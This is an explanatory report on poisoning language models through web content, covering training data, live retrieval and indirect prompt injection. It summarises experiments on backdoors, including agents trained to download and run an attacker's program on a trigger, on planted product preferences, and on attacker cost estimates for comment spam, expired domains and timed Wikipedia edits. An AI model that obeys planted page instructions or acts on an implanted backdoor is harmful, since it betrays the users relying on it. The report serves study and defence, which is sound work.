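# Poisoned web content in AI training data and in live retrieval: cost, detection, persistence and defences

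## How a web page reaches a model during training and during browsing

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. Many products built on these models also search the web or open pages while a person is using them. Text that anyone publishes online can therefore reach a model by two routes. The training route takes the text into the pretraining corpus, where it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. The retrieval route is used when a system fetches the text during use and places it in the model's context, the text available to the model while it produces a response.

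Attackers can exploit both routes. Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change what the trained model does. Retrieval poisoning means publishing false content so that a system finds and repeats it. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in outside content so that a model that reads it follows them instead of the user's.

Suppose a seller of water filters publishes a web page for a jug called the Larkwell. The seller falsely claims on the page that the jug removes all lead from tap water, and further down includes a sentence telling AI systems to recommend the Larkwell over other jugs.

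### The training route

A crawler, a program that discovers and scans websites automatically, first has to find the page. Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. According to Google's security researchers, it consists of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, including each page's source code and plain text. The archive lacks most social media because the crawler skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl finds pages through earlier crawls, sitemaps and news feeds, so it can miss a page that nothing links to.

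Developers of closed models rarely publish their filters, so open corpora give the clearest view of what happens next. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the process used for Dolma 3, an open corpus that draws 97% of its available documents from Common Crawl. First, a program extracts plain text from the page's code and discards menus and other boilerplate. Rule-based filters then drop pages that come from blocklisted addresses, have an unsuitable length, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter keeps a page only if it contains at least two very common English words and a classifier gives it a probability above 0.65 of being in English. A quality classifier scores the remaining pages, and the score a page needs depends on its topic. Another filter removes duplicate documents. Some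 developers also have a model rewrite the surviving text before training on it.

The Larkwell page is a single copy of ordinary English prose. The filters in that list measure form, source and style, and none of them tests whether a claim is true. They may well discard the page, as they discard most pages, but for reasons unrelated to what it says about lead. Simulations have estimated how much planted text gets through.

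If the page survives, it becomes one document among billions. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right prediction more likely. The page makes the model slightly more likely to continue a sentence about the Larkwell with praise for its lead removal. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant or agent. The developer doesn't choose these with water jugs in mind, so they may weaken the page's effect or leave it unchanged. The developer then releases the model, and the same weights serve every user, even if the seller has taken the page down by then.

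### The retrieval route

Retrieval starts when a user asks a question, such as which water filter jug is best for removing lead. Google's guide for website owners describes the next steps in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the features that put generated answers into its search results. The model writes several related queries, and Google's ordinary ranking systems pick relevant pages from the search index, the store of pages that its crawlers gathered earlier. A page missing from the index cannot appear in the answer. The system reviews specific information from the selected pages and produces an answer with links to them. Google calls this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation.

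A training filter mostly assesses each page by itself, while search ranking compares it with every other page that might match a query. For the query "best jug for lead", the Larkwell page would compete with pages from testing laboratories and consumer magazines, but for "does the Larkwell remove lead" it might have no competition. The second query falls into a data void, a subject on which so few reliable pages exist that unreliable ones fill the search results.

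A page can also reach the context without being ranked. The user may paste its address, or an agent (a system that carries out tasks such as booking a table or comparing products) may follow a link to it. A chatbot may receive the page as extracted text, whereas browser agents, according to Google's guide, may analyse screenshots, inspect the page's underlying structure and interpret its accessibility tree, the description that browsers supply to screen readers.

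The system then puts the developer's instructions, the user's question and the page into one context. Khodayari and colleagues identify a weakness at this step, which is that many applications have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data. The sentence addressed to AI systems reaches the model as text, just as the user's question does. The model will often ignore it, but how often depends on the model and the form of the page. If the model obeys and can only write answers, the user gets a bad recommendation. An agent can do more harm because it also chooses tools and moves between sites. Khodayari and colleagues list unintended actions and the exposure of sensitive information among the possible consequences.

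Producing the response does not change the model's weights, so the next user sees the Larkwell's claim only if a search retrieves the page again. The exception is a product that saves material from one session for later ones, because that material can include the claim.

### Where the routes overlap, and who controls the crawlers

Both routes involve hosting, fetching and text extraction. If the company hosting the Larkwell page removes it, neither a training crawler nor a search crawler can collect it again. According to the *Changelog* for Google's crawling documentation, Search, Shopping, News, Gemini (Google's family of AI models) and other products share one crawling infrastructure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it may use the results of one crawl for both training and search if a site admits its crawlers for both purposes.

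AI companies give their automated visitors different names for different purposes so that site owners can treat them differently. Owners state their wishes in robots.txt, a file that lists which visitors may fetch which pages. Google's overview of its own visitors separates crawlers, which discover pages automatically, from fetchers, which typically make a single request on a user's behalf. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, similarly sorts several AI companies' visitors into AI crawlers, AI search and AI assistants in its *Bot reference*.

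| Company | Training text | Search index | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Google | existing Google crawlers, subject to Google-Extended | Googlebot | user-triggered fetchers, such as Google-Agent |

Google is an exception. According to its list of common crawlers, Google-Extended is a name that site owners can write into robots.txt, not a crawler. It controls what Google may do with pages its other crawlers have already fetched, so a site's visitor log cannot show whether a Google visit served training. Google-Extended also applies to both training and live retrieval. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) says that it covers the training of Gemini models and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI (Google's platform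 for developers), but not AI Overviews or AI Mode. Those Search features have a separate control, which Google says does not affect AI training. In November 2026, Google published an explainer on the difference between training and grounding because the arrangement had confused people, according to *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (Schwartz, 2026).

Fetches made on a user's behalf often follow looser rules. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person initiated the visit, and Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. But Anthropic says sites can use robots.txt to block its Claude-User fetcher.

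Since the autumn of 2026, site owners have also been able to refuse training without refusing other uses, with one line addressed to several companies. On October 30, OpenAI announced in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it would honour a shared robots.txt signal and aimed to implement it in the coming months. Anthropic began recognising such a signal the same day, though a rule that names ClaudeBot takes priority over it. Google also said it intended to support the signal.

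These controls were not built to stop poisoning, and they protect against it unevenly. The Larkwell's seller owns the page and will admit every crawler. The controls matter more when an attacker writes on somebody else's site, such as in a comment section, because the site's owner decides which companies may collect the comment.

### Three kinds of planted content

The Larkwell page carries a false claim and an instruction, and an attacker might also plant a trigger. Each of the three depends on a different part of the system.

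Researchers call it belief manipulation when someone poisons data or writes pages to make a model assert or favour a claim, without using a trigger. A false claim can reach a model by either route, but retrieval suits a claim about one small product. When a user asks about the Larkwell, the system fetches the page to use its contents, and that page may be the only one in the context. In training, the same page would need to have a lasting effect on weights that billions of other documents also shape, so attackers usually repeat the claim across many pages. Training becomes more attractive when the attacker wants to influence answers on a broad subject, including answers for which the model never runs a search.

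Planted instructions are better suited to attacking retrieval than pretraining. During pretraining there is no user and no task to hijack. The model is only learning to predict text, so from a sentence telling AI systems to recommend the Larkwell it learns at most that web pages sometimes contain such sentences. Post-training teaches the finished assistant to follow instructions, which makes it useful but also lets an attacker exploit it by getting the same sentence into its context.

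A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Graf and colleagues give the example of a model that answers with nonsense whenever certain phrases come up, so that users can get no help on those topics. The link between phrase and behaviour has to be in the weights, so a web page containing the phrase has no special effect on a model without that training. Once the backdoor exists, the trigger can arrive in anything the model reads, including a retrieved page. An attacker could in principle use training to install the behaviour and retrieval to set it off, and a defender who monitored only one route would miss part of the attack.

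### Cost, detectability, persistence and defences

Comparing the routes takes four measures.

An attacker's cost is the pages, money, time, and special access or knowledge needed to get a given effect. On the training route, it depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training corpus. Graf and colleagues calculate this as the product of three probabilities: that the attacker can place text on the page, that crawling and extraction capture it, and that the filters leave it in. An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus, with an inclusion probability of *p*, must attempt about *n*/*p* placements. If *p* were one in 500 (a figure chosen only for illustration), ten documents would take about 5,000 attempts. The Larkwell's seller owns the page, so the first probability is one, but the seller has only that page. On the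 retrieval route, the cost comes from getting a page found and ranked for the right question.

Neither sum is very informative without the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker intended. Experimenters define success differently. If one counts every answer that mentions the Larkwell and another counts only answers that recommend it, their rates are not comparable.

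Detectability is the chance that someone who is looking will notice the attack, and it can differ at each stage. On the page, the sentence addressed to AI systems is easy to spot for anyone searching for such sentences, while the claim about lead looks like any other advertisement. When an answer draws on a retrieved page, it usually appears beside a link that a suspicious user can follow, but an answer that comes from the weights has no such link. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

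Persistence is how long the effect lasts after the attacker stops. In retrieval, it lasts while the page stays online, indexed and well ranked. Changes can take effect quickly. OpenAI says its search takes about 24 hours to adjust to an altered robots.txt file. In training, the effect can last as long as anyone uses the model, and Graf and colleagues note that repair may require retraining from scratch. Archived copies extend this further, since a developer can build next year's corpus from this year's snapshot. Blocking a crawler does not affect copies already archived; Anthropic describes a block on ClaudeBot as a signal to exclude a site's future material.

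The fourth measure, available defences, covers what can be done about an attack, at which stage, and how well it has worked in tests. The model's developer controls data curation and post-training. A search company controls ranking and spam removal, and Google's policies already forbid mass-producing pages primarily to manipulate its AI answers. Whoever builds the assistant decides how page text enters the context and which actions an agent may take without asking. Every defence also discards some good pages or interrupts some legitimate tasks, and test results that cover only the attacks stopped omit these errors.

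## Training experiments: how much poisoned text changes a model

The number of placements an attacker must attempt depends on *n*, the number of poisoned documents that must end up in the corpus. Researchers estimate *n* by adding a known amount of poison to a corpus, pretraining a model on it and testing the model's behaviour. Each combination of poison amount and model size needs its own training run, and because these runs are expensive, researchers use small models. They measure model size in parameters, also called weights, and text in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and predicts.

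### A fixed share of the corpus

Early poisoning experiments on large language models mostly targeted post-training, because pretraining was too expensive to repeat. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the tokens and was placed at random positions in the corpus. They then used clean data to turn each model into a chatbot, first through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, and then through direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

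Three of the four attacks were backdoors. When the trigger appeared, one made the model answer with nonsense, another made it repeat the private text in its context, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack, belief manipulation, covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer.

The nonsense backdoor survived both steps and worked on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the same models wrote as coherently as clean ones. The backdoor for repeating private text also survived, and at every size above the smallest it extracted more of that text than a hand-written attack did from a clean model. Belief manipulation survived too, and the chatbots tended to favour the attacker's choice on questions worded differently from those in the poisoned text. The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive. The trigger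 still affected those models' output, often making it incoherent, but a safety classifier found no consistent rise in harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the poisoned text in the nonsense attack by a factor of ten at a time. At 0.01% of the training data, the attack worked about as well as at 0.1%, and it still worked at 0.001%, or one million tokens. They could not tell whether the share of poisoned text or its absolute amount mattered, because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens and each percentage therefore corresponded to one fixed amount. If the share matters, an attacker has to publish more each time developers enlarge their corpora.

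### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, which produced 72 models.

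The attack was again the nonsense backdoor. Souly and colleagues counted it as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and is very high for nonsense. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had no visible protection from reading more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

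More clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects may cancel out. Dilution may be particularly weak against a backdoor. Training changes the weights in small steps, each computed from a batch of text, and a batch without the trigger does little to change the model's response to the trigger.

A second set of experiments supports the finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate versions, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point. The backdoor switched the model's language from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate, here the share of triggered outputs that changed language, depended on how many poisoned samples the model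 had been trained on. The model needed more poisoned samples when many were packed into the same batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that success depends on the number of successive training steps that include some poison, but they have not tested this directly. They also gave the same poisoned batches to early, middle and late versions of Pythia. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on.

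Further clean pretraining weakened the backdoor slowly. In one run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. The speed also depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data, though Souly and colleagues had only three examples, too few to establish a rule. They report in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a base model, one fresh from pretraining, and is little guide to the assistant that a developer would release.

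The count rule may not hold for other kinds of content either. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each item up to 256 times. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised less from the larger corpus when the number of copies was the same. Larger models needed fewer copies, which fits the explanation for Souly's result. But Souly and colleagues also saw no dilution when they kept model size fixed and used up to four times as much clean text, so model size cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree. The type of content might explain the rest, because a biography shares words and subjects with many clean documents, while a rare trigger shares almost none. A false claim about a water filter jug is more like the biography, so 250 copies of it may not be enough in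 a larger corpus.

One other kind of harm, a general loss of quality on clean text, does depend on the poisoned share of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that this loss grows as a power of the poisoned share and that larger models are more sensitive. They used larger shares than most attack experiments do and did not test whether an attacker could obtain a chosen behaviour.

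### Preferences without a trigger

Graf and colleagues' training experiments tested only belief manipulation. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one side, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety conversations.

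They scored each model by comparing the probability it gave to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would give the attacker's version the higher probability about half the time. The table shows how much higher this rate was, in percentage points, for a model poisoned at the 0.1% dose than for a clean model of the same size.

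| Parameters | Rise after pretraining | Rise after fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five base models learned the preference about equally well, but the two largest lost more than 85% of it in fine-tuning. At the lower doses, those two kept about 14% to 21%. A hundredfold difference in dose had little effect on the final result. The 1.3-billion-parameter model finished 2.3 points above its clean counterpart at a dose of 0.001% and 2.6 points above at 0.1%. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from noise, since the clean models' scores ranged from 51.3% to 56.5%.

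Two other experiments on false claims used very different proportions of poisoned text. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an article on medical uses of language models, Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a training set. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of finished models on false versions of facts the models had already learned. This reversed more than 55% of the answers, but at poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, which nobody could reach by publishing web pages.

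### Backdoors in agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and trained each to operate a computer by writing commands. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces successful attempts. Only the pretraining corpus contained poison, which was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever the trigger appeared.

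The experiments used two triggers. The injected trigger is a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, so this attack uses both training data and live retrieval. The natural trigger is any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can appear in the user's own request, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything after training.

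For each trigger, Hu and colleagues ran the agents 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts. Their main figure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 tries contained the attacker's command, on the grounds that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. They also report the success rate per single try. These are the results at 0.1% poison after all post-training, averaged over three training runs:

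| Parameters | Natural trigger, any of 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Injected trigger, any of 32 tries | Injected trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The injected trigger succeeded on 1.8% of individual tries, and 10.5% of prompts produced at least one success in 32 tries. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, that share would have been about 44%. The successes must therefore cluster on a minority of prompts, and on most prompts the attack fails however often the agent meets it. Results also varied between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and the natural trigger, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs.

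The control tests link the behaviour to the poison. The post-trained poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on 300 ordinary requests for commands. On the injected-trigger tasks, they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was removed or replaced by a harmless identifier. Clean agents never produced it, with or without a trigger. Poisoning did not reduce general ability, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model.

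Once a backdoor had survived supervised fine-tuning, the later stages barely changed it. For the largest agent and the natural trigger, success over 32 tries was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found much the same when an attacker supplies a finished model that already contains a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning cut success from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged. Their three models, of 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, showed no steady trend with size.

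The attack on Hu's agents weakened sharply at lower doses. Hu and colleagues tested the largest agent with the injected trigger, using one training run per dose. With 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of tokens), 0.8% of prompts produced a success within 32 tries, and the success rate per try was 0.04%. With 2,500 documents (0.0005%), those rates were 1.4% and 0.07%, and the agent produced no successes on the same tasks without the trigger. They attributed the higher success rates at the lower dose to chance. The lowest rate of poisoning they tried was 0.00005%, or 250 documents in the largest agent's corpus, with the natural trigger. It produced no successes after post-training, and 250 documents also failed at the two smaller sizes with either trigger.

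This result shows that the figure of 250 documents cannot be carried over to other behaviours or to finished products. It does not refute the earlier finding that 250 documents are enough. Hu's documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the earlier experiment, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text. The agents also had to produce one exact command after full post-training, which is a harder test than getting base models to write nonsense.

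### Why larger models kept less of a preference but more of a backdoor

At the same 0.1% dose, larger models lost more of a planted preference in Graf's experiment but kept more of a planted backdoor in Hu's. The experiments differ in several ways, and their ranges of model size overlap only around one billion parameters.

The most obvious difference is that the backdoor has a trigger. A preference can affect any conversation on its subject, so fine-tuning has some chance of weakening it. Clean fine-tuning data never contains the trigger, so it never directly penalises the backdoor. If larger models also absorb fine-tuning more thoroughly, that would explain both trends.

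Other results complicate this account. Zhang's belief manipulation survived post-training without a trigger in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size, while their triggered backdoor for harmful requests did not survive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, and made about 1% of the text synthetic stories and articles about AI systems, with no trigger. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate at which the base model chose the harmful option in test scenarios from 45% to 51%. After post-training, that model chose it less often than the model without the added documents. The effect of documents about well-behaved AI lasted through post-training. The model trained on them chose the harmful option 9% of the time, against 34% for the comparison model, when both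 were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. An untriggered tendency can therefore outlast post-training in a model five times the size of Graf's largest, at ten times the dose. Whether it does may depend on whether post-training reinforces or counters that tendency.

The studies also used different measures. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, whereas Hu's agents had to write out a command in full. Hu's single-try rates also rise with model size, so counting over 32 tries did not create that trend. Larger models may be better at reproducing an exact string, which would help them on Hu's test but not on Graf's. Zhang and colleagues compared probabilities as Graf did and still found lasting preferences, so the measure alone does not explain the loss. None of these studies scored the same models both ways.

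Dose is a poor explanation for Graf's result, because the training corpora grew with the models. At 0.1% poison, the largest model read about 52 million poisoned tokens and the smallest about 2.6 million, which should have given the largest a stronger preference, if anything. In Hu's main runs, every model read the same 100 billion tokens, about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, so model size and length of training relative to size changed together. When Hu and colleagues matched the corpus to the model in extra runs, attack success no longer rose steadily with size. With 50,000 documents and the injected trigger, success over 32 tries was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These were single runs, so the results may reflect chance, but they mean that the claim that backdoors strengthen with size rests mainly on results at one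 dose.

The form of the documents had a strong effect on success. Hu and colleagues compared poison that described the behaviour in prose with poison that imitated conversations in which an assistant displayed it. For the largest agent and the natural trigger, success over 32 tries was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with conversations. For the injected trigger, it was 10.5% and 0.0%. Graf and colleagues compared questions and answers with and without speaker labels. Removing the labels left almost no effect after fine-tuning at the two largest sizes, but this does not show that prose is less effective than conversation, because the unlabelled text was still a question followed by an answer. Hu's documents also covered many subjects, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts for each pair of rivals. In both studies, form changed the strength of the effect but did not reverse the trend with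 size.

The trigger is still the most plausible explanation for the conflicting results, and dose is the least plausible. A proper test would plant both a preference and a backdoor in the same models, using the same kind of document and the same post-training, and would apply both measures. The post-training has to match because Graf's models had only supervised fine-tuning, while Hu's had two further stages.

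### What small models cannot show about frontier models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3, a commercial model from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion. If the number of poisoned documents matters, 250 would still be enough to plant the nonsense backdoor in a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If their share of the training data matters instead, matching the dose given to the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 14,400 documents. For Hu's experiment, which used 2,500 documents, the equivalent range is 2,500 to 375,000.

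Neither Hu and colleagues' trend nor Graf's can safely be extrapolated to frontier models. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, which span a sevenfold range of sizes, but acknowledge that they could not afford to check. Extending Graf's trend in the same way would suggest that planted preferences vanish in large models, but the largest model in that range has 1.3 billion parameters.

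Frontier training also includes stages that most of these experiments left out or shortened. Many developers end pretraining with a phase of higher-quality data, often called midtraining. The timing of poisoned text could therefore matter a good deal. Wei and colleagues found that models with one billion parameters best retained text from the last quarter of pretraining, while text that appeared only in the first quarter had faded by the end. Tice and colleagues obtained most of the benefit of their well-behaved documents by adding them only in the final 10% of base training. A clean final phase might weaken earlier poison, while poison that reached that phase could have a larger effect than its share of the data suggests. Hu and colleagues list this among the questions they did not test.

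An attack that fails on a small model may still work on a larger one. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their backdoor for harmful requests produced incoherent text partly because the models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. Hu and colleagues used one fixed command in their attack and did not test whether poison could teach an agent to adapt its actions to the machine it is running on, or to insert subtle flaws into the code it writes. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers test for this at full scale by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and checking which ones remain at the end.

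## Pipeline simulations: how much planted text survives data curation

In the training experiments, researchers put the poison straight into the corpus. Souly and colleagues added their 250 documents by hand, so no crawler had to find them and no filter could discard them. An attacker who can only publish on the web needs a crawler to collect the text and the filters to keep it. Anthropic's announcement of that experiment described getting text included as the attacker's main difficulty, ahead of the number of documents. Researchers have since estimated the odds of inclusion by pricing expired web addresses, simulating comments on ordinary websites and tracing text that real saboteurs have published.

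### Expired addresses and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to show that an attacker could afford to poison a web-scale dataset. One of their two attacks exploits datasets published as lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, which may happen months or years after the list was made, and nothing guarantees that an address still returns the same image. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed name controls what every later user downloads from it.

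Carlini and colleagues measured ten image datasets of this type. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each one, which is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired during the nearly a year its makers spent collecting it. To find out whether people still downloaded the older datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of an earlier attack in two of the datasets and found none.

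These datasets still circulate as lists of links. By the paper's 2024 revision, LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, CC3M and Conceptual 12M came with cryptographic hashes, which let users check whether a file has changed, but the check is optional. COYO-700M and VGG Face had no hashes that would stop the attack. Neither did MMC4, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb, which all appeared after the paper's first version.

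Developers of language models mostly use stored copies of text, such as Common Crawl's snapshots, and buying a domain later does not alter a stored copy. The other attack plants text just before a copy is made. Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and it copied the articles in a predictable order. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues compared past snapshots with the edit history, without making any edits, and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. They expected limits on rapid editing and bans to keep a real attack well below that. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

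A poisoned snapshot can stay in use for years. Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Olmo 3 open models, contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). The corpus's makers removed markup and very short pages from this copy but did not apply the long series of filters they used on web pages. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.04% of the corpus, while Common Crawl supplies 76%. An estimate of how much planted text survives from ordinary web pages therefore has to include the filters, which Carlini and colleagues did not study.

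### HalfLife: from comment forms to the corpus

HalfLife, the method of Graf and colleagues, follows a comment that an attacker posts on somebody else's website until it either drops out or enters the corpus. It estimates the three factors of the inclusion probability, which cover placing the text, capturing it and getting it past the filters:

P(inclusion) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

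*P(injectable)* is 3.4%. In a sample of 100 archive files from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with a comment system. Of these, 84,429 appeared to accept comments from people without an account.

*P(captured)* is 71.9%. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, so it misses any comments that a script loads.

Running the pages through Dolma 3's filters gave a *P(not filtered)* of 5.5%. Three successive filters passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, and 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 is about 0.055.

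The resulting inclusion probability is about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 740, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013), or about 167,000 at the 0.15% rate.

Most of those 190,000 pages have no open comment form, so an attacker with automated tools would search all of them but post only about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)).

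Neither number accounts for moderation. To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on private copies of common website software. They detected comment forms from the pages' code, which does not show whether a site blocks automated posts or holds comments for approval. If moderators and spam filters removed a hypothetical 90% of comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post 63,000. Graf and colleagues also used Common Crawl as a substitute for large AI companies' private crawlers, and Dolma 3 as a substitute for their private filters.

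The Dolma 3 training mix repeats the highest-quality web pages up to seven times. This could help the attacker, because a comment planted on one of those pages could also appear several times.

### Why 250 comments are not 250 documents

The estimate of 190,000 pages combines a threshold from one experiment with an inclusion rate from another, and the texts in the two experiments differed greatly in length. The poisoned documents in the training experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens at the usual rate of four tokens to three words. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, which is 3% of the 420,000 tokens in the training experiment's 250 poisoned documents.

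Nobody has tested whether the number of poisoned documents or the amount of poisoned text matters more. Souly suggests that success depends on how many training steps contain some poison, which would favour many short comments over a few long documents. Anthropic points out that an attacker with one guaranteed page could make it longer, which assumes that the amount of text matters. Dolma 3's filters limit that option because they discard very long documents.

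The poisoned share of the corpus might also matter, particularly for false claims without a trigger. The lowest dose in Graf's own training runs was 0.001% of tokens, which would be about 59 million tokens in the final Dolma 3 mix of 5.93 trillion. The table applies the HalfLife rates to all three possibilities, assuming 50 tokens per comment and no moderation.

| Amount the attacker must match | Comments in the corpus | Comments posted | Pages tried |
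|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents of any length | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| 420,000 tokens | 8,400 | 210,000 | 6.2 million |
| 0.001% of Dolma 3's tokens | 1.2 million | 30 million | 880 million |

The largest estimate, 30 million comments, is more than 4,000 times the smallest, 6,300. A small group could plausibly post 6,300 comments, but 30 million would require a spam operation large enough that site owners and search companies would probably notice. A snapshot of two to three billion pages should contain 70 to 100 million pages with open forms, so a shortage of places to post would not by itself prevent even the larger attack.

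The documents differ in content as well as length. Those that planted the nonsense backdoor were largely random tokens, whereas HalfLife's simulated comments were readable prose. Dolma 3's filters are more likely to remove the nonsense, so the figure of 190,000 pages is best read as a lower bound for the backdoor attack. It is not an estimate for planting a false belief, and no experiment has found a fixed number of documents that is enough to do that.

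### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that adverts placed automatically through advertising networks don't reach text corpora, although advertising looks easier for an attacker than commenting because they can pay to appear on thousands of sites without asking each owner. The study examined more than one million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, since a script fills the slot only when a browser opens the page, and none of the slots contained a text advert.

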